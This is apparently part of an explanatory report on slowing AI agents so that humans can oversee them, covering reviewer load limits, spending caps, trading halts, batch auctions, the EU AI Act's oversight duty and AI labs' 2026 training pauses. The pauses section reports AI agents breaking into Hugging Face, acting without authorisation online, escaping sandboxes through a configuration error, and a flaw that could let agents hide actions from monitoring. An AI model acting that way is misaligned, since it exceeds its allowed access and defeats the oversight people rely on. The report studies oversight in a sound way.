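But a chip shortage wouldn't slow every exchange. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models, which usually run faster. A shortage could therefore delay fast exchanges between the leading models but bring them sooner between weaker ones. Abundant chips wouldn't remove every limit on speed either. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found a fixed delay of about five milliseconds per step, which limits a language model that writes one token per step to about 200 tokens a second, however many racks the provider owns.

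### Limits that owners and websites choose

Owners can also slow their agents on purpose. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum review load for each human reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system slows down, pauses less important agents or calls in more reviewers. Suppose 50 agents each take three actions a minute, or 9,000 an hour in total, and one action in a hundred needs approval, which makes 90 approvals an hour. Two reviewers who spend two minutes on each can handle 60, so the company has to either slow the agents to two-thirds of their speed or add a third reviewer.

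Slower agents would relieve only some of the strain that Reid and colleagues describe. They name four practices that systems of many agents put under stress:

- Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agents and people who caused it. It becomes harder when the records lie scattered across many agents.
- Authorisation means making sure that someone with the right to do so has permitted each action. It becomes harder when agents pass work to one another.
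- Oversight means that people can see what agents do, understand it and intervene. Volume and speed strain it directly.
- Evaluation means testing whether the system is fit for its purpose. Agents that pass their tests alone can still fail as a group.

A rate limit mainly helps oversight. Some remedies for the other problems slow agents down as a side effect, such as Reid and colleagues' proposal to recheck an agent's permission at every sensitive step instead of checking it once at the start.

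Spending caps work without a reviewer. *When Damage Outruns Detection*, a newsletter from TinyFish, which sells services for web agents, reports that payment networks are building caps specifically for agents. It also reports that 97 automated alerts went unread at Knight Capital, which is a good reason to use limits that don't depend on someone reading a warning.

Websites can refuse agents altogether. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20 percent of web domains. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker) reports that from 15 September 2026 Cloudflare will block agents by default on new domains, but only on pages that show advertisements, and that site owners can change this setting. Cloudflare (2026) lists the same defaults in its changelog. Both texts date from July, so they can't show what the change did. TinyFish overstates the plan, writing that Cloudflare would block agents by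 default from September 2026.

The plan covers programs that fetch pages for a chatbot or operate a browser for someone. Cloudflare puts agents that complete a purchase in a separate category. Agents that call one another through a protocol don't need to open a page with advertisements, so this block would barely slow them and might encourage owners to use protocols.

### Trading halts

US exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the present rules, a fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 index stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 percent stops it again, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. These halts were triggered four times in March 2020. Since the Flash Crash, individual shares have also had price bands. If a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

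A 15-minute trading halt lengthens the time to harm because no program can trade until it ends, however fast the program is. This gives people time to work out what is happening. A five-minute halt might be too short if they need ten minutes to respond.

Halts can also fail. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts in 471 US shares and funds made it harder for traders to price funds that contained the halted shares. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading after a 5 percent price move and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent move. Prices hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, and regulators then suspended the rule. One common explanation is that investors hurried to sell before the market closed. Limits this close to ordinary price movements may cause the rush that regulators want to prevent.

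### Batch auctions

Halts respond to emergencies, but in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a permanent change. Exchanges now process orders one by one as they arrive, so whoever is first gets the trade. Under the proposal, exchanges would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price.

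Suppose a seller is offering a share at $100 when news makes it worth $101. Two trading firms see the news. One needs 10 microseconds to send an order, and the other needs 50. Today the faster firm buys at $100 and gains a dollar. The slower firm gets nothing, so both have a reason to pay for faster equipment. In a batch auction, both orders arrive in time and the firms bid against each other, which raises the price close to $101 and gives most of the gain to the seller.

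Speed still matters if the news arrives just before the interval closes, when only the faster order gets in:

> share of cases in which speed decides = difference in speed ÷ length of interval

Here that is 40 microseconds ÷ 100,000 microseconds, or 0.04 percent.

Budish and colleagues supported their case with data on two investments that track the same index, a future that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in New York. When one price moves, a trader can profit until the other catches up. Such opportunities lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Spending on speed over those six years changed who earned the profit on each opportunity but left its size about the same.

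Language-model agents would need much longer intervals. If one agent replies in one second and another in eight, a tenth-of-a-second interval doesn't help the slower agent. With a five-minute interval, the seven-second difference would matter in 2.3 percent of cases. Few stock traders would accept such a wait, but a shopper comparing contractors' offers probably wouldn't mind it.

### What the EU's oversight duty requires

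Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure.

The duty was due to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery, according to the National Law Review. Companies therefore have at least another year to establish practices that the duty might later forbid.

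The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Lawmakers explicitly required this for certain biometric identification systems, where, as a rule, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have confirmed it. For other uses, an owner could argue that a stop button is enough, and a regulator could reply that the button is useless if the harm is done before anyone can press it. Courts will probably have to decide how much speed the duty allows.

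Share trading, advertising auctions and ordinary shopping aren't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 won't slow agents in most of the domains where they are likely to interact fastest. Separate EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their open orders at once.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped some of their own work in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code, and said that stricter security had caused great cost and delay. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had also stopped two weeks of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on models it was preparing for release. Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*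 (2026) reported that Anthropic temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after its test agents took unauthorised action on the internet.

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company paused the training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and some succeeded. The company repaired the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

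The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

Anthropic's latest pause was still in force in early December. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company would delay the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said no security incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller internal research continues and that Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress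 on security falls short.

These pauses barely change the dates estimated above. They lasted days or weeks, while the estimates differ by years. They also applied only to training and internal research, so customers' agents kept running. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released new models in September and November, and that nobody outside the company can check when it had planned to start the delayed training.

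Anthropic's other new rule requires it to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using that model to make later ones more capable. The wait gives people a fixed time to find a problem before the new model affects its successors.

### Does competition wear the brakes down?

A company that slows its agents while its rivals don't may lose business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of a commercial race to the bottom. He recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days but set a 14-day period for his own company, Anthropic. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter period to investors and competition. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that a company that races to set a good example also induces its rivals to race.

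Stock exchanges have dropped some rules that slow trading and kept others. Taiwan's exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Budish and co-authors later argued that exchanges have little reason to adopt batch auctions on their own, because they make money selling fast connections. The US rule for trading halts, in contrast, has lasted more than three decades. All US exchanges stop together, so none loses customers to another, and the rule costs almost nothing on an ordinary day.

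An approval step inside one company delays each of its orders but doesn't slow its competitors. Owners will probably drop approvals first for small, routine purchases, where a rival's faster reply can win the customer and a mistake costs little. They have more reason to keep a spending cap, which adds no delay and protects their own money.

Harm to other people is harder to prevent, because an agent's owner gains little from doing so. Somebody with authority over all the agents then has to limit their speed. An exchange or online marketplace can make every agent that uses it wait, but nobody has that authority on the open internet.

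Amodei wants Congress to set common rules for AI developers, since voluntary measures bind only the companies that adopt them. Lifland doubts that national rules would be enough, because the US lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks necessary. Limits on agents' speed would be easier to enforce across borders than limits on training, at least in markets, because a trading halt applies to every order an exchange receives, wherever the agent runs.
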